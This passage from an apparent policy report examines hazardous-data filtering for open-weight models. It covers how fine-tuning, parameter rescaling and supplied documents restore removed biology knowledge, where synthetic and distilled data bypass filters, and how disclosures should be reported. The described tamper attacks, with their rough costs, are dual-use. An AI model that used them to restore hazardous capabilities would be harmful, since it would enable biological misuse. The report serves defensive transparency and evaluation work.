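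Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest document-filtered model needed about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to do equally well on medical text, and the largest token-filtered model needed over 7,000 times as much. Both gaps grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, in protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. On ranking mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while the filtered model gained 0.071. The filtered models' gain from scale was therefore about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins, with an interval of 13% to 60%, compared with 99% on other proteins.

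Glarou and Jaggi's figures are less encouraging for document filtering. This table shows how much filtering raised task loss on medical questions, so higher numbers mean the model lost more medical knowledge.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

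The effect of document filtering stays roughly the same as model size increases. Token filtering becomes more effective, but some of the jump at the largest size may come from a change in the filter, which removed 20% of tokens at that size and 15% at the others.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measure the effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by 10%. If filtering always adds 0.3 to the loss, the filtered model matches an unfiltered one trained with 8 times less computation when the unfiltered loss is 3, and 21 times less when it is 2. The ratio of computation grows even though the gap in loss stays the same. That can't be the whole explanation, since Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models improved more slowly on medical text as they grew, and the studies used different tests. But a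 developer that says its filter "gets more effective with scale" should state which measure it used.

All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, and the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that got through the filter. Accuracy is especially risky to extrapolate because it can stay near chance across a range of small models and then rise in larger ones.

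A developer could partly test its extrapolation by using the smaller filtered models to predict the full-size filtered model's score, and publishing that prediction with an interval before testing the model. If the prediction failed, readers would have good reason to distrust the rest of the extrapolation. If it succeeded, the estimated score of the unfiltered twin would be more believable, though it would still be a guess about a model that nobody trained.

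## What should be reported about restoring the removed knowledge?

A filtering claim for an open-weight model needs an estimate of how much further training, or how much supplied text, brings the removed knowledge back. Test scores describe only the model as released, and anyone can later train it on the missing material or give it documents to read before it answers. For example, a developer might truthfully say that its model does no better than guessing on questions about hazardous virology. If a weekend of training on public papers could change that, readers who relied on the statement would badly misjudge the release.

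### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the WMDP team's papers on worrying topics in biology. These papers are close to ideal material for an attacker because they include the sources of the exam questions. Each run took about 10,000 steps (small updates to the model's parameters) and covered 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. They count filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after this training. Their filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one.

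Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps, so the researchers estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much training. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own unrelated documents is therefore unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

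Ten thousand training steps is still not much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, and write that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The second figure doesn't follow from the first, because the run didn't restore the unfiltered model's score. A successful run might cost $60 or $5,000, and nobody can tell which from the experiment. A developer should therefore state whether the score had been restored when training stopped, for example after 300 million tokens.

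O'Brien and colleagues say anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text. Data about real weapons could be harder to assemble than data about a harmless stand-in. But they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

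### Why one attack isn't enough

The amount of training needed also depends on the attacker's method. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They trained both models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, then tested them on held-out questions. The unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the strongly filtered one scored 45.3%.

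Rosati and colleagues then rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters, which left its answers unchanged but altered how it responded to training. After the same number of training steps, the rescaled model scored 54.0%. Rescaling the unfiltered model to slow its learning lowered its score to 42.7%, below the original filtered model's score. They conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance is an artefact of how its parameters were scaled.

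That conclusion seems too strong. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the ordinary unfiltered one, although with only three runs of each, the difference could be chance. The gap disappeared on the questions used for training, but a model can do well on those by memorising answers. The runs were also only about 3% as long as the originals. Even so, an easy change that the original researchers hadn't tried removed much of the measured advantage.

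Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason not to assume that knowledge a model lacks will be hard to restore. They construct a simple model that contains no information about a task and show that it can learn the task in a single step. How fast a model learns depends on how its parameters respond to training as well as on what it knows at the start.

If testers restore the knowledge for $80, an attacker needs to spend at most $80. A failed $80 attempt doesn't set a minimum, because a better attack might succeed for less. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own tests and think other attacks would probably work better. A developer should try several kinds of attack and report the cheapest one that worked.

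### A hundred thousand tokens

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of attack. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of their training data, then trained the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as unfiltered ones did. This took 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The *Deep Ignorance* models had not caught up with unfiltered models after training on about 3,000 times as much text.

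The two results are compatible. Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller models and removed a different subject. They also measured how well a model predicts the next word in medical writing, which might improve partly because the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas answering virology exam questions requires specific facts. A developer could make the removed knowledge look easy or hard to restore by choosing between these measures, so it should report both.

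The units used to report how much training restores the removed knowledge need the same care. In one experiment, the text needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens for the smallest model (113 million parameters) to 100,000 for the largest (1.03 billion). The largest model had trained on about nine times as much text, so the amount needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. But larger models use more computation per token, so the computation needed rose about sevenfold. Someone could describe this experiment as showing either that filtering becomes easier to undo as models grow or that undoing it takes more computation.

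Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to make filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but its losses on biology questions were somewhat larger. A developer using this method would also have to disclose that it had trained on some of the removed documents, since readers would otherwise assume that the model had never processed them.

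### Does resistance grow with the model?

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model by scrambling the model's internal representation of it. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model. With both methods, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up, but that share fell faster with model size under RMU than under filtering.

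At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with single tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one treated with RMU. Removing whole documents, which is the kind of filtering developers usually describe, raised the amount of text needed to only 1.5 times that for RMU. *Deep Ignorance* reported a tenfold advantage for filtering, but its subject, measure and competing safeguards were different.

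Protein models offer a test closer to actual biological design. Maiwald and colleagues further trained models that had not seen viral proteins or their close relatives, using the missing viral proteins. They counted performance as restored when a model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The ranges reflect differences between tests.

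| Parameters | Predicting viral proteins | Ranking mutations in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Below 0.04 | Below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Even the most expensive case cost only $47 to $79 in computing and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The damage to other abilities was small. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on viral proteins closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 units and raised the error on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026. So the resistance to restoring removed knowledge reported for language models is weak or absent here, at least for models of this size and with mostly public data.

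Restoring the removed knowledge takes more compute in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also report that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found. The evidence for this is good up to 650 million parameters but weak beyond that. Processing each token takes 4.1 times as much compute in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 650-million-parameter one. If both needed the same number of tokens to recover the ability to predict viral proteins, the larger one would take about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24. More frequent tests of the largest model would have shown whether it needed more tokens.

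The figures for predicting proteins also come from the slowest group to recover, which was viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, performance on proteins from pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover. Performance on proteins from influenza A and other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first test, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less. A developer that published only the highest figure would overstate the protection against the viruses that people worry about most.

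An attacker may not need the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its average score for ranking mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. On a second set of viral tests, the filtered model closed only 33% of the equivalent original gap.

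### Supplying the text instead

Filtering alone did little to stop the *Deep Ignorance* models from using a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking helped by making the models bad at using such passages. But every defence they tested, including filtering with circuit breaking, failed when they both trained the model further and gave it the passage. This is probably because the further training undid the circuit breaking and the passage supplied what the filter had removed.

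The researchers had played down the problem of supplied text in a footnote, arguing that an attacker could simply read the passage. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026, he wrote that he was somewhat worried the paper had made filtering look better than it is, and that it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. He thought he had judged the danger by the chatbots of summer 2025. A year later, he was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran his experiments, even though he can write code himself.

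His experience is with software, so it doesn't show that a model would help as much in a laboratory. But it weakens the argument in the footnote, because someone who can find and read a paper may still need help planning the work or understanding why it failed. O'Brien fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and wants them to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material that someone gives it.

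A developer can test the footnote's argument by giving people a harmless laboratory problem and the relevant papers, letting half of them also use the filtered model, and comparing the results. The model's ability to read the papers matters little if using it makes no difference, but if it helps a great deal, a low score on questions without documents is a poor measure of how useful the model would be to an attacker.

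### Is a higher cost worth having?

Filtering open-weight models can still be useful even though a determined attacker can get around it, because not every attacker is skilled or well funded. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people can't train a language model at all, and that their $50 estimate assumes somebody has already prepared the data. An untrained attacker would also struggle to judge whether the retrained model's answers were right.

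Restoring the knowledge should also cost more for larger models. If a model 100 times as large needs 100 times the computation per token, the $50 run would cost $5,000, even if the larger model needs no more text. That would deter some people, though not a state or a well-funded group.

Restricting data could add to the protection, but only for data that isn't already public, such as the new laboratory measurements that the Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model mostly lost performance on those families, and training on the other viruses did little to compensate, so an attacker would probably need data on the particular family.

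Making the removed knowledge harder to restore is worthwhile because it can delay misuse and exclude some people, but nobody can judge how worthwhile it is until the developer reports how hard restoration is. The strongest argument against its value is that only one person has to restore the knowledge, since that person can upload the new model for everyone else to download. An attacker can also skip the filtered model if an equally capable unfiltered one is available.

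### What to publish

The developer should describe in general terms what testers trained the model on, such as scientific papers, exam questions or unrelated text, and whether an attacker could easily get similar material. It should report how many tokens and how much computation the training used, and the approximate cost of preparing the data. It should also say how many kinds of attack the testers tried, how many times they ran each one and how much effort they put into improving them. The developer can report all of this without publishing instructions for an attack.

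Scores at several points during retraining are much more informative than a final score. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the model treated with RMU was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but most of that difference disappeared almost immediately. Someone who saw only the starting scores would have wrongly chosen RMU as the stronger safeguard. Tests should be closest together at the beginning, because if a model has already recovered by the first test, the result gives only an upper limit on how much training it needed.

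Developers should also compare every score with an unfiltered model's. Maiwald and colleagues point out that earlier researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it on the viral genomes its developers had left out. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability this restored, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. A developer that can't afford to train an unfiltered version of its full-size model could run the same attacks on smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models.

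A disclosure might look like this, with invented scores on a test where guessing gives 25%.

| Tokens of further training | Filtered | Unfiltered | Filtered, with documents | Unfiltered, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 44% | 71% | 75% |
| 1 million | 28% | 45% | 72% | 75% |
| 10 million | 33% | 47% | 73% | 76% |
| 100 million | 41% | 50% | 76% | 78% |
| 300 million | 46% | 52% | 78% | 79% |

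Without documents, the filtered model passes the unfiltered model's original score of 44% after between 100 million and 300 million tokens of further training. By that standard, the attack has restored the knowledge. But the filtered model is still 6 points behind an unfiltered model given the same further training, so an attacker who had access to both would do better to start with the unfiltered one. With documents, the filtered model is only 4 points behind before any further training. A developer that published only the first two scores in the top row could truthfully say that its model scored close to guessing, and readers would not learn that a few supplied papers raise the score to 71%.

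Outsiders can check these figures more easily than most other figures in a filtering disclosure, because they have the weights and can try their own attacks. If someone restores the knowledge with fewer resources than the developer reported, the developer should publish the lower figure and reconsider any safety argument that relied on the higher one.

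## How should synthetic data, distilled data and later training stages be covered?

A developer can filter its web text well and still train the model on trillions of tokens that never went through the filter, many of which may come from other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The team pretrained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were synthetic. A hazard filter applied only to text collected from the web and other existing sources would have checked at most about 12 trillion of those tokens.

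Other developers work in much the same way. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the supplier DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 19.7 trillion, or 23%. But the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of pretraining, so the average alone would mislead readers about the data used in those phases.

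### Training that happens after the filter

Mid-training is the most obvious gap, because developers choose its documents partly for their technical content. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in four stages of mid-training. Between the end of the first mid-training stage and the end of the fourth, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%. Some of the science gain probably came from practice at reasoning rather than new facts. Still, anyone testing for hazardous knowledge after the first stage would have tested a model much worse at science than the finished one.

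Post-training can also use a lot of data. The last round of fine-tuning on example answers used 330 billion tokens, 60% as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models from start to finish. They did no instruction tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether ordinary post-training would bring back some of the removed knowledge.

Reinforcement learning is harder to filter because much of the text doesn't exist until training starts. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy worked in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox (an isolated computer), and a checking program scored the result. A developer can screen the tasks in advance, but a model with a live search tool can open a page that the filter would have removed. The reward then strengthens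 the answer it based on that page. For hacking, the tasks may matter more than the text, since a model rewarded for breaking into practice systems could get better at hacking without reading a hacking manual.

The team then merged the five copies into one model by combining their parameters. A merged model is affected by all the data its component models were trained on, so a disclosure has to cover the training data for each of them.

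A filtering claim can leave out the data used to train the starting checkpoint. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the model card, *Kimi-K2.5*. Kimi K2 had already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If another developer did the same but introduced a hazard filter only for the second run, it could truthfully write that it had filtered all 15 trillion tokens of the new model's training data. Yet about half the tokens that shaped the model would be unfiltered, and the model might retain most of what it had learned from them.

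Later training can also bring out abilities that its data doesn't cover. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text alone was enough to activate the model's visual reasoning, probably because pretraining had already tied images to text. Hazardous knowledge might similarly stay hidden in a base model that answers questions badly, then appear once the model has learned to answer them well. Developers should therefore test the finished model, even if they have already tested an earlier checkpoint.

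### A clean page that gains a paragraph

Developers rewrite text so that they can train a model on the same fact several times without it memorising one wording. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* describes how Moonshot did this with knowledge-rich text. Moonshot wrote prompts for different styles and perspectives, split long documents into chunks, and had a model rewrite each chunk using the previous rewritten chunk as a reference. It rephrased the text at most twice.

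Suppose a web page about the history of a vaccine laboratory mentions in one sentence that the staff adapted a virus to grow in a new type of cell. The classifier scores the page 0.1, so it stays in the training data. The developer then asks an unfiltered model to rewrite the page as a detailed article for science students. That model was trained on the laboratory's original papers, and it adds a paragraph on how the staff adapted the virus. The classifier would score the new version 0.9, but the developer considers the page already filtered and doesn't run the classifier again.

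The damage depends on how often this happens. Consider again the invented filter that left 50,000 hazardous documents among 959 million retained ones. The developer has a model rewrite 200 million retained documents, chosen at random, and trains on both versions. If one rewrite in 2,000 gains a hazardous passage, that adds 100,000 hazardous documents. The 200 million also include about 10,000 of the hazardous documents that the filter missed, and the model now sees a second version of each. The total is

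50,000 + 100,000 + 10,000 = 160,000,

more than three times as many as before.

The developer's published figures for its filter, including the removal share, recall and false-positive rate, are still true. Experts who read 100,000 retained documents would still find about five hazardous ones, because the rewrites aren't in the retained set. Planted documents wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they test the filter, which worked. Even comparing small paired models wouldn't reveal it if the developer trained them before adding the rewrites.

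Sampling the rewrites separately would reveal the problem quickly. About 110,000 of the 200 million are hazardous, so experts who read 20,000 should find around 11. The developer could also run the original filter on all the rewrites, which needs no experts. Every source page had passed that filter, so any rewrite it flags must have crossed the threshold during rewriting. Many of these would be false alarms caused by a change of style, but reading some would show what kind of detail the rewriting model tends to add.

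The rate of one in 2,000 is made up, and a real rate could be far lower. There is better evidence that rewriting models add material in general. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that turning web documents into Wikipedia-style pages sometimes produced references and web addresses that didn't exist. This shows that rewriting can add details that weren't in the source, though not that it would add a weapons protocol. Developers sometimes add material deliberately. The K2 Team used synthetic text partly to "add content that is scarce or absent in natural data", such as explicit reasoning.

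A model's additions could be dangerous even if they contain many mistakes. The K2 Team didn't check most of its synthetic mathematics against correct answers or run most of its generated code. It argues that flawed text is still worth keeping because a document is a long series of predictions to learn from, and an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" spoils only one of them. If that is right, a model could also learn a good deal from a hazardous document with several errors.

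O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP team's papers on worrying biology to make the content wrong, hoping that a model trained on the false versions would be even harder to teach the truth. One set of rewrites contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other inserted school-level cell biology wherever possible. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the rewrites made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test questions. Another possibility is that some correct facts survived the rewriting. Either way, a developer shouldn't exempt rewritten text from its filter because it is inaccurate.

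### What the teacher knew

Synthetic data made by rewriting starts from a document, but in distillation a teacher model may answer questions entirely from its own knowledge. Filtering the student's web text does not affect what the teacher has already learned.

Tracing the teacher can take more than one step. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at Pleias and several universities, describes a training set called SYNTH. The researchers fine-tuned two helper models on material from a frontier model, one to write questions and the other to write reasoning and answers. The helpers turned about 80 million tokens of source text, mostly from Wikipedia, into almost 80 billion tokens of training data. A developer who named only the helpers, because they wrote the text, would leave out the frontier model and Google's Gemma 3, the base model for the question writer. If any of these models could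 produce hazardous virology information, some of it could end up in the student's data.

The researchers' results suggest that tying the text to a source limits how much of the teacher's wider knowledge passes into it. A student model with 600 million parameters did well for its size but lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to the narrow choice of source articles. The gap would probably have been smaller if the teacher's wider knowledge had passed freely into the text.

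Distillation may pass on more than facts. The researchers retrained the same student on the same questions and answers, but without the reasoning that preceded each answer. Its factual recall fell by only 0.5 points on average, but its score on NuclearQA, a test about nuclear topics, fell by 10 points. The student therefore seems to have learned from the model-written reasoning how to use its knowledge of the subject. A classifier trained to spot hazardous facts could easily miss such reasoning. This is one test of one small model, but it is a good reason to include worked reasoning in a filter's labelled examples.

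A student model does not necessarily inherit all of its teacher's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues (2025) used distillation on filtered data to suppress a capability in models of up to 500 million parameters. What the student inherits depends heavily on which questions the developer asks the teacher and which answers the developer keeps.

What a student model learns also depends on which of the teacher's answers are blocked. A teacher can be capable of detailed answers about hacking while a separate program blocks the most dangerous ones. A student trained on the remaining answers would learn little about hacking, even though the teacher's training data was unfiltered. A disclosure should therefore state whether the teacher's training data was filtered and, separately, whether safeguards were active on its answers when the developer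 collected them. A developer that runs an open-weight teacher on its own computers can turn such safeguards off.

### The allegation about Kimi K3

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can establish when it is unclear which models, if any, a model was distilled from. Moonshot released a preview of this open-weight model in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement to "refined training and data recipes". Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale.

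The allegation remains unproven. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' complaints that there was no evidence for it. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reported that some people doubted Moonshot could have distilled Fable in the 15 days between its release on 1 July and the preview of K3. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic had commented officially when that article appeared.

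The circumstantial evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude is ambiguous. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers. That could be a trace of distillation, or of the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. The article also says Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Chinese officials had previously called such claims groundless.

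Hacking tests are also inconclusive. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on an evaluation by the British and American governments' AI institutes. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's safeguards would have removed advanced hacking. This is possible, but Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, which could also lower the score. K3 may also simply be less capable than the American models, since GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored only 24.4%. A published list of K3's data sources and the models that generated its training data would at least give readers a specific statement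 to test.

### A table for every stage

A developer could report all of this in one table, with at least one row for each stage. A stage that mixes several kinds of data needs several rows. SYNTH, for example, replaces pretraining, mid-training and post-training with a single stage, which would otherwise get only one row. The entries below are invented.

| Stage and source | Tokens used | Origin | Generating model | Was its training data filtered? | Text screened by the same criteria? | Share of tokens removed |
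|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | None | Trained from scratch | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pretraining, web | 6 trillion | Crawls up to March 2026 | Unknown for some pages | Unknown | Yes | 1.8% |
| Pretraining, rewrites | 3 trillion | Retained web text | Model A | No | Yes, after rewriting | 0.6% |
| Mid-training, papers and textbooks | 400 billion | Licensed collections | Assumed none | Not applicable | Yes | 5.2% |
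| Mid-training, questions and answers | 200 billion | Retained web text | Model B | Its developer doesn't say | Yes | 0.9% |
| Post-training, example answers | 50 billion | Distillation | Model A, safeguards off | No | No | Not screened |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 billion, from 2 million tasks | Staff, Model A and live web search | Model A for tasks, the trained model for attempts | No for Model A, yes for the trained model except as listed above | Tasks only | 0.3% of tasks |

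This developer could truthfully say that over 98% of its tokens had passed through the hazard filter. That would be misleading because the 50 billion unscreened tokens in the table, though only about 0.5% of the total, are direct answers from an unfiltered model with its safeguards off, and they come near the end of training. Such a source can look even smaller. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would come to 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of Kimi K2's pretraining data.

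A developer that reports the share of data removed should state what it counted. If a teacher model refuses 3% of questions and the filter removes 1% of the answers, the developer should report the two figures separately, because only the second measures what the filter removed. For reinforcement learning, the number of tasks and a list of the tools available to the model are more useful than a token count alone.

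Unless the filter is perfect, the column about the generating model's own training is necessary even if the developer screens everything the model writes. A classifier trained on web pages and scientific papers may do worse on chatbot prose, and the developer may never have measured its recall on such text. Using a generating model that never learned the hazardous material adds protection that doesn't depend on the classifier. Screening is still needed when the generating model was trained on filtered data, because whoever trained it might have filtered for biology but not chemistry.

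Naming the generating model takes little effort, and some developers already do it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* names Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct as the teacher, so a reader can look up what the developer disclosed about that model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the sources of new synthetic data as "stronger open-source models" and in-house ones, which leaves a reader little to look up.

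### When nobody knows where the text came from

The developer will have to enter "unknown" in some cells of such a table. Web pages rarely state whether a person or a model wrote them, and a web crawl today will collect text from models whose training nobody has documented. The developer shouldn't label crawled text "human-written" merely because it didn't generate the text itself.

A developer can still narrow the uncertainty about how much of its web text is model-written by publishing how much it crawled in each period. Pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are much less likely to contain chatbot answers than pages collected in 2026. If the developer estimates the amount with a detection program, it should also publish the program's error rates, since a program that wrongly flags 2% of human text would mislabel 120 billion tokens out of 6 trillion. If it has no good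 estimate, reporting the amount as unknown is more useful than giving an unsupported number.

Even without knowing what share of web text was written by models, the developer can put all of it through the same filter and measure recall separately on model-written documents. It could plant known hazardous examples written by several models and check how many the filter catches. The unknown share would matter a great deal if the filter caught 95% of human-written examples but only 70% of model-written ones, and less if recall were similar on both.

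The developer should also distinguish "unknown" from "not disclosed". Nobody can determine who or what wrote every web page, but a supplier that generates trillions of tokens for a developer knows which models it used. The developer can ask for that information in the contract, along with the right to publish it. If the supplier refuses, the developer should record the refusal in the table as "not disclosed". The developer should also trace a teacher model's own teachers back to the first model with no public account of its training data, name that model, and write "unknown" for anything earlier.

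## Which proposals and documentation standards could a filtering disclosure follow?

Nobody appears to have published a reporting standard specifically for hazardous-data filtering. A developer would have to borrow from standards for documenting datasets, models and tests of dangerous capabilities, or from a medical guideline on diagnostic tests.

Without a shared standard, filters are hard to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computation it spent on filtering. The computation figure helps readers judge whether a developer used a less computationally demanding filter when it had the resources to run a better one.

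Official work has concentrated on testing finished models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, according to ExecutiveGov. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists filtering as a safeguard that limits what a model can do, alongside unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. But that listing doesn't specify what a developer should report about filtering.

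### Six questions about a filtering result

The nearest thing to a standard is a list of questions that Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, posted online in early 2026.

He was replying to an Anthropic employee who had explained why the company didn't think filtering was the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. The employee gave no figures, but wrote that removing only narrow, weapons-related information had little effect on what models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought a filter strong enough to work would probably make models much less useful for science.

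O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked, in substance:

- How did the loss of dangerous abilities compare with the loss of related dual-use knowledge, measured against an unfiltered model?
- Was the filter a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages?
- If useful knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it by training on additional safe data?
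- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design longer tasks for the model to carry out?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

These questions are useful partly because O'Brien asked them about a negative result. A reader needs details to check a claim that filtering "didn't work", just as they would for a claim that it did. If Anthropic used a crude keyword list and didn't replace what it removed, the result may be weak evidence about better filters. A reporting standard should therefore apply to failures as well as successes, especially since other developers may abandon filtering because of a failure they can't examine.

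The last question may be the most valuable because its answer affects how to interpret everything else. For example, the claim that "filtering would remove too much biology" could be a measurement on a large model or a guess based on a small one.

As a standard, though, the list has large gaps. It doesn't cover what counted as hazardous, the share of data removed, the filter's error rates, synthetic data or the effort needed to restore the filtered knowledge. These gaps are understandable, since O'Brien was writing a forum comment about one company's experiments.

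### STREAM

The most detailed standard in a neighbouring area is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in a model card or similar document. It is intended as a checklist for developers and a way for outsiders to identify what a report leaves out.

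The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on a team member's earlier checklist, and then combined the drafts. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a nearly final version on two real model reports to see whether they reached similar scores, and the team clarified the wording where they didn't.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. When people grade a model's answers, for example, the report must at least state whether the graders largely agreed. For full credit, it must give a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or explain why none is suitable. A report gets 1 point for fully meeting a criterion, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum and 0 otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion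 that applies.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a developer uses a published test whose designers measured human experts' performance, its report must repeat those scores. This rule would be valuable for filtering disclosures. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card refers readers to the GPT-4o card for the filters, and under such a rule that reference would not count, even if the older card had described the filters fully.

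The team also wrote a three-page template of prepared sentences for developers to complete. One part covers the whole report and another covers each test. Many of the sentences offer a choice, such as whether the tested model "was / was not" identical to the released one. The developer has to delete one of the options, so it can less easily leave something out by accident than in ordinary prose. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

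STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A report could meet every criterion while describing a bad test, as long as readers could tell it was bad. For some criteria, a developer can earn full credit by explaining why it didn't do the work, such as by briefly saying why nobody compared an automated grader with human experts. A filtering standard built the same way could give full marks to a developer that never trained an unfiltered model and said that the cost was too high. Those marks would be fair for openness, but readers could easily think they showed how well the filter worked.

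### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had worked on STREAM. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

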